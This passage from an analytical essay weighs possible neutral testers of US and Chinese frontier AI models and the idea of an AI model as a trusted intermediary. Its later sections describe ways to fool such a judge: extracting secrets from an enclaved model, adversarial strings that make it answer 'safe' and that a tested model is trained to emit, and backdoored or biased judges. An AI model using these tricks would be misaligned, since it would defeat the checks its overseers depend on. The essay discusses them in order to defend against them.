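Outsiders used the findings selectively. The 2019 report did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference, but it strengthened American officials' case against the company, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The immediate cause was an American trade restriction, which British officials thought would prevent the centre from giving enough assurance about some future products. The restriction undid much of what Huawei had gained by opening its code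 to the British state for a decade.

The company had put up with all this because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. An American developer doesn't sell to China, so it has no such reason to open up to a body that China trusts. The US government would have to want something in return, such as the same access to unreleased Chinese models.

### Candidates for testing AI

No existing body is ready to do this job for the United States and China. Four have some of what it would take.

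| Body | Who pays | Who does the work | Has it tested a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Each government funds its own institute | Staff of the national institutes | Its members have, but the network has no testers of its own |
| Singapore | Its government | Its AI Safety Institute, based at a university | Only a small commercial Google model, inside an enclave |
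| United Nations | Member states | A scientific panel of 40 experts, with no laboratory | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No budget in Xinhua's account of the founding | No staff named there either | No test known |

The network (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) has by far the most skill. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models, and in 2024 they ran a joint exercise with Singapore on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. But the United States is a member and China isn't, so Chinese officials would see a test by the network as a test by America and its friends. The network could be more useful for testing a Chinese model, if Beijing ever agreed to that.

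Singapore is a more plausible neutral intermediary. It belongs to the network but not to China's new organisation, and it depends on both powers, since American warships use its naval base and China is its largest trading partner. This dependence gives it a reason to be fair to both, but also exposes it to pressure from both. Its institute tested a Google model without seeing the weights, so the test shows little about whether the institute could guard a frontier model's secrets against two of the world's best intelligence services. Under an order like the American one of June 2026, Singaporean testers would also need a licence from Washington, so Washington would decide who counted as neutral.

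The UN has the widest membership. Its AI panel assesses research and doesn't test models, so a UN inspectorate would need new money, staff and a mandate. If the mandate came from the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto it.

China's own candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), though the UN secretary-general attended the signing. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union is on the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation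 Organization has been formed with 29 countries*.

WAICO's three goals are cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and joint governance, according to Anadolu's *What to expect from China's global AI conference*. Model testing isn't one of them. WAICO might one day help its members examine Chinese models, many of which they use, but American officials would have no more reason to believe its findings than Beijing would to believe the network's.

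The United States also objects to international control of AI in principle. Dawn reported that it had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies when Xi promoted WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025 as a body that could set rules for AI. At the same group's 2026 meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and added that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Xi, who chaired the meeting, had called in July for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation".

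A neutral tester would not have to be a regulator. It could report to two governments, have no power to stop a release, and dissolve after one test. The United States already lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. But a president who has promised to resist outside control would find it awkward to let even an outside body with so little power into an American laboratory.

### An AI model as the intermediary

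If people and institutions are the weak point, the two sides might use a machine instead. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argued in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party. It would read both sides' secrets and release only an agreed kind of answer.

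The proposal's simplest example is an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt asking which number is bigger, and rules that each input must be a whole number and the output must be "first" or "second". Each sends in a number, and the model answers. Cryptographers can already solve this puzzle without AI, but the proposal is meant for questions that are too messy to write as a formula.

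For example, a regulator may want to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want to show the regulator its systems. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and database. It can answer only "yes" or "no", and both sides learn if it finds a violation.

A safety test could work in a similar way. The American developer would supply transcripts of its new model attempting a set of hacking tasks. China would supply its secret marking guide, including what it knows about which attacks would work on its own systems. The trusted model would read both, report whether the new model had crossed the agreed threshold, and then lose all memory of both.

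Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements. The model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The system must control exactly what information goes in and out, and let users verify that it is running the right model, prompt and limits. The model must also be capable of the task and trustworthy. They say that all three requirements can only be partly met today.

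To show what fully meeting these requirements might look like, the researchers imagine a chip with an open model built permanently into it. Users could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. Its only memory would be the kind that loses its contents when the power goes off, and it would sit inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. It could reply only with a number from 1 to 10. In practice, they would start with secure enclaves or ask a neutral party to host the model, which brings back part of the problem the model was meant to solve. They acknowledge that there is no standard for who should run it.

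Using an AI model as the intermediary removes the risk that a person will be bribed or will reveal secrets when debriefed at home. Users must still trust that the system can't leak the information it receives. This guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it rests on judgments about how the model behaves, not on a mathematical proof.

The researchers also tested whether a model could give the right answer. They generated a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, coloured each point, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are weak evidence about today's models. The model did better at writing a program to check the colours, which suggests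 using ordinary software for the precise parts of a test.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, say they built the first working version of the idea. They found that putting a model in an enclave was not enough, because users could get it to reveal the other side's secrets in its answers. They therefore trained the model to resist such requests and added a second stage that checks each answer and rewrites any that give something away. In their tests, leakage became negligible, and the model's scores on unrelated tasks fell by less than six percentage points. The tests covered tasks such as answering questions about a private document, not judging whether another AI is dangerous. A Chinese ministry would also worry that they assumed everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer and left out attacks that work by measuring things such as timing or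 power use.

### What would have to be true

A trusted model could settle a question between the United States and China only if both sides accepted the same model. It would probably need to be open-weight so that each could inspect it. But anyone with the weights can also search privately for text that fools the model, as Shumailov and colleagues warn. A developer could find a string of words that makes the trusted model answer "safe" and train its own model to write those words in every transcript. The two sides could make this harder by choosing the trusted model at random from several open models after the developer had handed over the transcripts.

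The judge might also have a hidden bias towards the country that made it. The governments could run two judges, one American and one Chinese, in the same enclave and release both verdicts. If either had a backdoor, the two would sometimes disagree, and the governments would know to investigate. If each wrongly cleared one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would clear only one in 25. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because developers in both countries train on much the same text and, by the American account, some Chinese models have learned from American ones.

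The transcripts would also have to be genuine. To ensure this, the enclave would have to run the tested model itself, so it would need room for both models.

Finally, the two governments would have to accept a verdict that nobody can explain to them. A human inspector who reports that a model is dangerous can be questioned about the evidence for years, but an AI inspector can't be once its memory is erased. If the developer disputed the verdict, the two sides could rerun the test and would probably get the same answer, but that would show only that the AI inspector was consistent, not that it was right.
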